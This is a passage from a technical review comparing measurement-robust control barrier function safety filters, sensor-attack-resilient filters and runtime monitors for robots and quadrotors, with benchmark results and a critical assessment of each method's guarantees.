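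GUARDIAN, which gets its error bound by verifying a neural network, also checks every possible state. Rober and colleagues first solve a Hamilton–Jacobi problem for a function V that is nonnegative only at states from which the machine can stay safe within its input limits, whatever the disturbances. At each step, the filter calculates the lowest V that the desired command could lead to from any possible state. If that value is negative, the filter substitutes the command that makes the lowest V as high as possible.

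This can work even when some of the possible states are already unsafe. Between 233 m and 236 m along the runway in the simulation, the range of possible aircraft positions extended past the runway's edge. GUARDIAN commanded the maximum right turn, and all 100,000 sampled trajectories that fitted the measurements stayed on the runway. The proof relies on the true state having been safe one step earlier. Some amount of steering would keep it safe, and GUARDIAN steers at least that hard in the same direction.

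The theorem requires a single input with one safe direction for all the possible states near the boundary. This requirement held in the one-dimensional comparison where no command satisfied the MR-CBF condition, because the possible states never reached both boundaries at once. The requirement fails for an obstacle that the robot could pass on either side.

### Covering only the drift

In August 2026, Rober and colleagues proposed a filter that doesn't require one steering direction to suit every possible state. Their drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) takes the worst case only in the part of the barrier condition that doesn't contain the input:

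min_s [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where s ranges over the possible states. Since L_g h comes from the estimate alone, the filter steers to whichever side the estimate suggests.

For the velocity-controlled robot near a round pillar of radius 1 m, this permits slightly more than checking every possible position. Suppose the estimated distance is 1 m, ε = 0.4 m, and the robot is moving sideways at 1 m/s:

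| Filter | Fastest permitted approach (m/s) |
|---|---|
| MR-CBF | 0.19 |
| Duality filter with the exact hull | 0.55 |
| DMR-CBF | 0.60 |

At 0.60 m/s, the barrier condition fails at some possible positions, by up to about 0.05 m/s. The robot's margin might then shrink slightly faster than the condition allows, but this doesn't mean the robot would hit the pillar. The difference is larger at high sideways speeds. The DMR-CBF doesn't limit sideways speed, even though the condition can fail at any sideways speed above 4.4 m/s.

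The DMR-CBF isn't always the more permissive of the two. In the example where u = 2 is safe, L_g h is zero at the estimate and the lowest slack is −0.103, so the DMR-CBF permits no input. Like the MR-CBF, it treats the drift and the input separately, so it doesn't account for the input helping where the drift is worst.

After choosing a command, the filter can check whether it is safe for every possible state. It calculates

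Γ(u) = L_g h(x̂)u − min_s L_g h(s)u,

which is the most that the input's effect could fall short of its effect at the estimate. If the left side of the DMR condition is at least Γ(u), the command satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state. If every command passes this check, the safe set is forward invariant.

The certificate is least useful when the filter intervenes. The filter normally changes a command only enough to make the left side of the condition zero, so the command can pass only if Γ(u) is zero. Γ(u) is zero for the robot facing a flat wall, where L_g h is constant, but not for a robot moving diagonally past a pillar. The certificate therefore mostly covers commands that the filter left unchanged, and Rober and colleagues don't report how often commands passed it in their tests. A command that fails may still be safe, but the theory doesn't prove it.

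### Learning the margin

The DMR-CBF has to search for the worst drift at every step. The neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) replaces this search with a small network that takes the estimate and its error bounds and outputs a margin to subtract. This margin can't be negative, so the NMR-CBF is never less strict than the ordinary filter using the same estimate.

Rober and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce the DMR-CBF's margins. They then simulated complete runs and adjusted the network to reduce a combined penalty for unsafe true states, changes to the desired command and large margins. This shrinks the margin where the simulated robot stays safe without it.

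The NMR-CBF has no formal guarantee. The network can output too small a margin, particularly in situations unlike its training data, and nothing in the condition corrects this.

### The 2026 benchmark

The quadrotor flights that sometimes ended in a collision under the ordinary filter were part of a larger benchmark, in which Rober and colleagues compared the filters on two simulated machines. They again did 1,000 runs per filter at each error level. A run counted as a timeout if the machine avoided the obstacle but did not reach its goal in time.

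The first machine was a double integrator moving in a plane, with limited acceleration and 20 seconds to reach the goal. Each position coordinate could be wrong by up to ε, which ranged from 0 to 0.5, and each velocity component by up to half as much. The DMR-CBF and NMR-CBF had no collisions at any ε. The online-tuned R-CBF had none up to ε = 0.2 but failed increasingly often from 0.3. The duality filter was slow and sometimes timed out. GUARDIAN timed out more often and also had collisions, since an obstacle with two sides violates its assumptions.

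An R-CBF with both parameters fixed at 1.0 was slow at low error levels but became faster as the error grew. The filter intervened less because larger errors more often made the obstacle seem further away, not because it adapted to the error.

The second machine was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, four inputs, and limits on its tilt and altitude. The researchers left out GUARDIAN because solving its Hamilton–Jacobi problem is impractical in 12 dimensions. At ε = 0.3, the results were:

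| Filter | Unsafe (%) | Timeout (%) | Time to goal (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7 | 0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| R-CBF, tuned online | 15.7 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| Duality | 0 | 2.0 | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| DMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| NMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 4.56 | 0.57 |

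At ε = 0.1, only the ordinary filter had any unsafe runs, and the duality filter timed out in 3% of runs.

The duality filter's computing time may be a bigger obstacle than its caution. At 45 ms per step, it could update only 22 times a second, even on the desktop workstation that ran the benchmark. For the planar machine, it took 2.73 ms, compared with 0.61 ms for the DMR-CBF, 0.31 ms for the NMR-CBF and about 0.25 ms for both GUARDIAN and the ordinary filter.

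Since none of the 1,000 runs was unsafe, the failure rate under these conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But the errors were random, so few runs had an error close to the worst possible one. The NMR-CBF was also trained on runs with fixed errors drawn in the same way as those in the benchmark, so the benchmark tests it under conditions similar to its training. Neither the DMR-CBF nor the NMR-CBF was tested with a deliberately misleading estimate like the one in the Segway simulation.

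The original MR-CBF wasn't among the baselines, so the benchmark doesn't show how much either new filter improves on it. At ε = 0.3, the error bound exceeded the obstacle's radius of 0.25 m, so an MR-CBF on a velocity-controlled robot would have had no usable input. The benchmark machines aren't velocity-controlled and need different barrier functions, so only a test could show whether an MR-CBF would have had a usable input on them.

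### Is the duality filter conservative?

Tan and colleagues say their filter has minimal conservatism, while Rober and colleagues call it overly conservative. Both descriptions are reasonable because the two groups use different standards.

For a given barrier function, α and set of possible states, the duality filter with an exact hull permits every input that is safe for all of those states, so no filter that covers them all can permit more. But when the machine could pass an obstacle on either side, the inputs that are safe for every possible state may all be slow. The DMR-CBF is faster because it gives up in advance on covering every possible state. It can choose a side, but its theorem no longer ensures that the choice is safe for the machine's true state.

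The tasks also differed, since Tan and colleagues' systems had to stay inside a region and Rober and colleagues' machines had to get around an obstacle. Even with an obstacle to get around, the duality filter's extra caution had little effect on the quadrotor's performance. With that filter, the quadrotor took 0.1 seconds (about 2%) longer to reach the goal than with the DMR-CBF, and it timed out in 20 of 1,000 runs. A designer who needs the guarantee might well accept the delay and the timeouts.

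### The quadruped trials

Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR-CBF on the Unitree Go2 robot, which had collided in three of ten trials when using the ordinary filter. With the same sideways bias and the same kind of odometry drift, the robot completed all ten trials without a collision when using the NMR-CBF. The NMR-CBF let the estimated position come closer to the first obstacle than to the second, because less drift had built up by the time the robot reached the first.

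If both filters were equally reliable, all three collisions would still occur in the ordinary filter's trials about 11% of the time. The recorded paths are better evidence, since they show that the ordinary filter failed because of the bias and drift that the NMR-CBF allowed for.

The researchers set the NMR-CBF's error bound to cover both the drift, which they had measured in earlier runs, and the bias, which they had added themselves. The trials therefore show that the learned margin works when the bound is correct. The researchers didn't test the DMR-CBF on the robot.

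### Relaxing the margin when the robot is stuck

A designer can also keep the MR-CBF condition but calculate its error bound and Lipschitz constants locally, as van Dolderen does in the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (2025). The thesis's filter, CALM-CBF, uses a smaller error bound where the robot's position estimate is more accurate. To estimate the Lipschitz constants, it divides the workspace into cells, samples the slopes of the relevant functions in each, and uses only the cells that the robot could reach within two control steps.

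A setting β determines which of the sampled slopes the filter uses as the Lipschitz constant. At β = 100, the filter uses the steepest one, while at β = 90 it first excludes the steepest tenth. When the robot is close to an obstacle and making little progress, a supervisor lowers β and the speed limit together. It raises them again when the robot has more space and is moving well.

Van Dolderen tested this on a simulated square robot, 1 m wide, with direct control of its velocity. To measure conservatism, he took the width of the opening where the robot got stuck and subtracted the robot's 1.41 m diagonal. The result is the spare width that the filter required, averaged over three runs:

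| Filter | Course with gaps (m) | Cluttered course (m) |
|---|---|---|
| MR-CBF, one error bound everywhere | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| MR-CBF, local error bound | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| CALM-CBF | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The reported 68.5% reduction is the drop in spare width from 1.08 m to 0.34 m on the cluttered course. Most of it comes from the local error bound, which the original MR-CBF definition already allows. Compared with an MR-CBF that uses the same local bound, CALM-CBF reduces the spare width by only 17% on the cluttered course and 24% on the other. This further reduction still mattered, because only CALM-CBF reached the goal. On the course with gaps, the narrowest opening was 1.75 m wide, which leaves exactly 0.34 m to spare, so no filter could have reduced the spare width much further there.

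Relaxing the margin loses the safety guarantee. The thesis proves safety only for β = 100, and β averaged about 93 in a run with default settings. The supervisor also relaxes the margin close to obstacles, where an error is most likely to cause a collision. Lowering the speed limit makes a collision less severe and reduces the part of the penalty that depends on ‖u‖, but it doesn't replace the missing margin.

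Ignoring the slopes that the thesis treats as outliers can make the margin too small. For example, the distance to a flat wall changes by 1 m for each metre travelled straight towards it, and by less for each metre travelled diagonally. If the sampled pairs of points lie in random directions, the 80th percentile of these slopes is about 0.95. At β = 80, the margin would then be about 5% too small for an error directly towards the wall, although every sampled slope was accurate.

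Even at β = 100, the sampled slopes can be too low. The error bound is also three standard deviations of Gaussian noise, which the thesis equates with 99.7% confidence, but for a two-dimensional position with equal noise in each direction, a circle of that radius contains only 98.9% of errors. CALM-CBF had no collisions in its six runs on the two courses, but six runs are too few to show how much risk the relaxed margin adds. When van Dolderen raised the maximum noise by 50%, the robot got stuck again.

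## Can the system tell that its error bound has failed?

The data the filter uses may not show that the error bound has failed. For example, if the position estimate of the robot approaching the wall is always 0.4 m short of its true position, its logs look the same as those of a robot with a perfect sensor that started 0.4 m further back.

To detect that its error bound has failed, the system needs extra information, such as a reading from a second sensor, a measurement that differs from the model's prediction, or a sign that an image is unlike the training data.

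### Comparing measurements with predictions

An observer predicts each measurement, so comparing the prediction with the actual reading takes almost no extra computation. The earlier observer for the robot at the wall updates its estimate at the rate u + 2(y − x̂). The sensor noise is at most 3 cm and the estimate settles to within 5 cm of the true position, so from then on the reading and the estimate can differ by at most 8 cm. A larger difference proves that one of the assumptions behind the bound is wrong.

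Suppose the sensor suddenly starts to read 40 cm short and is otherwise exact. The difference between the reading and the estimate jumps to 40 cm, which is easy to detect. But the observer then pulls the estimate towards the false reading. After 0.8 seconds the difference has fallen to 8 cm, and the estimate is 32 cm wrong.

A gradual fault is harder to catch. If the bias grows by 10 cm per second, the difference never exceeds 5 cm, although the estimate is 40 cm wrong after 4.5 seconds.

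### Images unlike the training data

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan score each measurement by how unfamiliar it is to the neural network that estimates the state, and they make the error bound proportional to this score.

They tested two ways to compute the score. The first, a deep ensemble, trains five networks from different random initial weights and uses the variance of their estimates as the score. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The second, SCOD, needs only one network. It stores a compressed record of the training loss's curvature with respect to the network's weights, and gives a high score to inputs that don't match this record.

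Neither score directly measures the size of the error, so the designer has to calibrate it. For each calibration measurement with a known true state, the method divides the error in each state component by the score. The largest ratio for each component goes into a vector φ. If Unc(y) is the score of a new measurement y, its error bound is

ε(y) = ‖φ‖ Unc(y).

This replaces the fixed ε in the measurement-robust condition, so if the score doubles, the margin does too.

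The first test used a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. Its network estimated the distance and direction to an obstacle, and had trained only on circles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. Yun and Azizan then placed squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m in the car's path. They ran each filter 1,000 times:

| Filter | Reached goal (%) | Got stuck (%) | Collided (%) | Time steps when the distance error was within its bound (%) |
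|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6 | 18.4 | 18.0 | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 20.6 |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7 | 66.3 | 0 | 70.3 |

The SCOD version had no collisions, but its bound on the distance error held only about a fifth of the time. The MR-CBF theorem therefore can't explain why the car stayed safe. The Lipschitz margin may have been larger than necessary, or many of the errors may have been in a harmless direction.

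SCOD was good at recognising unfamiliar scans. In a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar scan, the unfamiliar one had the higher score about 96% of the time. But the filter also needs a measure of how wrong the estimate is, which is harder to get. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more on unfamiliar obstacles, so its bound held more often, but the car usually got stuck.

The calibration also discards measurements whose scores are more than one standard deviation from the average. Without this step, a few measurements with low scores and substantial errors would make φ very large. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all the measurements, the SCOD version got stuck in 72% of runs. The step makes the filter usable, but it can remove the cases in which the network was wrong despite a low score.

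In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera to avoid an obstacle while its ordinary controller steered it toward a collision. The network had been trained on high-contrast scenes with a sphere, but the test scene had a cube in simulated fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials when it used the ordinary filter and in none when it used either version of ATOM-CBF. The robot had no goal to reach, so this test doesn't measure how much the extra caution would interfere with reaching one.

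Yun and Azizan describe their safety evidence as empirical. A guarantee would require the error to stay below ε(y) on unfamiliar measurements, but φ is derived only from familiar ones. Conformal coverage doesn't extend to unfamiliar data either. The score could also stay low while every estimate is wrong, for example if someone knocks the camera slightly out of line and its images still look ordinary.

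### An adaptive bound is still an assumption

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a method that starts with a margin assumed to be safe and reduces it using data from the running machine. At each step, the software compares the observed value of h with the value the model predicted. If the observed value is lower, the shortfall is the margin that step required.

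The software keeps an evidence score for each smaller margin it might use. In one example, it tests whether the shortfall exceeds the margin at least 10% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each step within the margin multiplies the score by 1.05, and each step beyond the margin multiplies it by 0.55. If the shortfall does exceed the margin at least 10% of the time, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A run of 62 steps within the margin raises the score from 1 to above 20. The software can check the score after every step without weakening this guarantee. Conditions may get worse later, so the method also needs a limit on how much the risk can increase.

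This test checks for errors in the machine's model and assumes that the software observes the true state. If the position estimate always reads 0.4 m short, the predicted and observed values of h are both wrong by 0.4 m, so the shortfall is zero and the evidence supports the smallest margin available. Online-tuned R-CBFs have a similar weakness, because they adapt only to the uncertainty that the estimator reports. A second sensor can provide the independent evidence about the state that adapting a bound doesn't.

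### Redundant sensors

Suppose the robot at the wall has two position sensors, at most one of which is wrong. If one reads 1.4 m and the other 1.8 m, one must be wrong, but the robot can't tell which. It can still stay safe by obeying the barrier condition at both positions. With α(h) = h and exact readings from the working sensor, this limits its speed to 0.2 m/s. If a third sensor also reads 1.8 m, the first one must be wrong.

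*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to linear systems with p sensors, up to s of which can give arbitrarily false readings because of a fault or an attack. There is no list of which sensors are false, so the software searches, for every group of p − s sensors, for states that would explain that group's recent readings. At least one group contains only working sensors, so the true state is always among these states. The filter then looks for one command that satisfies the barrier condition at all of them.

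The result depends on how much redundancy the machine has:

- If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the true state is the only plausible one.
- If any p − s sensors are enough, but some groups of p − 2s are not, there may be several plausible states, but only finitely many.
- If some group of p − s sensors is not enough, some attacks are undetectable, and there can be infinitely many plausible states.

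If at most one sensor can be faulty, the robot at the wall is in the first situation when it has three sensors, the second when it has two and the third when it has one.

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, two for each position coordinate and velocity component. Three sensors gave false readings that were consistent with one another. The data fitted four possible starting states, and the filter kept both the true trajectory and the false one within the limits. The theorem guarantees safety only if the filter always finds a permitted command.

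The number of groups can grow quickly. Eight sensors with one possible fault give eight groups, but 20 sensors with five possible faults give 15,504. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses a bound to avoid much of the resulting computation.

### Tests with noise and nonlinear motion

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise in the working sensors, up to a known limit. Each plausible state then becomes a small region, and the filter subtracts a margin to cover it. The method therefore still needs an error bound, but only for the working sensors.

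The secure filter was tested on a real quadrotor that had to stay inside a 6 m square. The quadrotor had two copies of each horizontal position and velocity reading, and one of the eight readings could be false. The test covered four kinds of false reading: a constant value, added noise, a scaled value and a shifted value. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor left the square in every case except added noise. When the secure filter was switched on, the quadrotor went back inside and continued its route.

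The second set of readings was an exact software copy of the first, so the two sets differed only by the error the researchers added. Real sensors would also have separate noise, and they could fail together, as two cameras might in the same glare. If two of the robot's three position sensors wrongly read 1.4 m and the third correctly reads 1.8 m, the method will output 1.4 m. The limit on the number of faulty sensors is therefore an assumption too, but engineers can make it more plausible by choosing sensors that fail for different reasons.

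*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for nonlinear systems. The method reconstructs a past state from each group of sensors, predicts the readings that should have followed, and rejects the group if the actual readings differ too much.

One simulated vehicle had five sensors, two of which gave false readings. Without the secure filter, the remote controller's data showed the vehicle following its path while the real vehicle left the permitted area. The secure filter kept it inside. Any three of these sensors are enough to determine the vehicle's state, but only while it is moving. Stopping after an alarm could therefore make it harder to work out which sensors are wrong.

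### The cost of a late alarm

At 1 m/s, a failure that goes undetected for 0.3 seconds takes up 0.3 m of margin. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s², it needs another 0.5 m to stop, so the designer must reserve 0.8 m in addition to the normal error margin. With only 0.3 m in reserve, the robot would have to stay below about 0.53 m/s.

The choice of α also limits how long detection can take. Suppose a robot that commands its speed directly is approaching the wall as fast as the filter allows, and its position estimate freezes. With α(h) = kh, the filter keeps allowing a speed of k times the last measured distance, so the robot reaches the wall after 1/k seconds, wherever it was when the estimate froze. A detector that needs 0.3 seconds can respond in time if k = 1, when the robot takes one second to reach the wall, but not if k = 5, when it takes 0.2 seconds.

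A faster detector usually raises more false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence that a learned barrier function no longer satisfies its safety condition. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, the monitor raises an alarm only when its evidence score reaches 20. If each new observation multiplied the score by 1.5, this would take eight observations, or about half a second at 15 observations per second. An alarm is evidence against the barrier condition, not a prediction that the machine is about to become unsafe.

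### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to increase ε, but this can leave the filter with no permitted command. For the robot an estimated 1 m from the round pillar, no velocity, not even zero, satisfies the MR-CBF condition if ε increases to 1.2 m. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) also warns that there may be no single command that satisfies the constraints for every possible sensor fault.

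Tan and colleagues had their quadrotor switch to a zero-velocity command whenever the secure filter had no solution. This was a reasonable fallback in their test because the flight controller still had accurate readings. A drone that has lost its velocity estimate may be unable to hover, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, plan the fallback before anything fails. They point out that a drone that simply lands when an alarm goes off could come down in trees or on a road. Their method uses a recovery set, which contains safe states in which the machine can remain without its camera-based estimate. For a drone, these could be states in which it is at rest on suitable ground. During normal operation, the controller takes only actions that leave it a way to reach the recovery set. This resembles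 the backup-set method, but the fallback controller can use only measurements that remain accurate when the camera-based estimate fails.

The designer must choose how much estimation error to tolerate before switching to the fallback. A larger tolerance makes normal operation more cautious, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate the alarm so that it detects errors beyond this tolerance with high probability. If the anomaly score is poor, calibration makes the alarm go off more often than necessary, whereas in ATOM-CBF a poor score can make the margin too small.

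This calibration needs examples of the failures that the machine will encounter. Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft that steered along a runway using a camera and a network trained in clear morning weather. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately got worse, and without the fallback method the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. An engineer who expects rain can collect calibration runs in it, but the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of failure missing from the calibration data.
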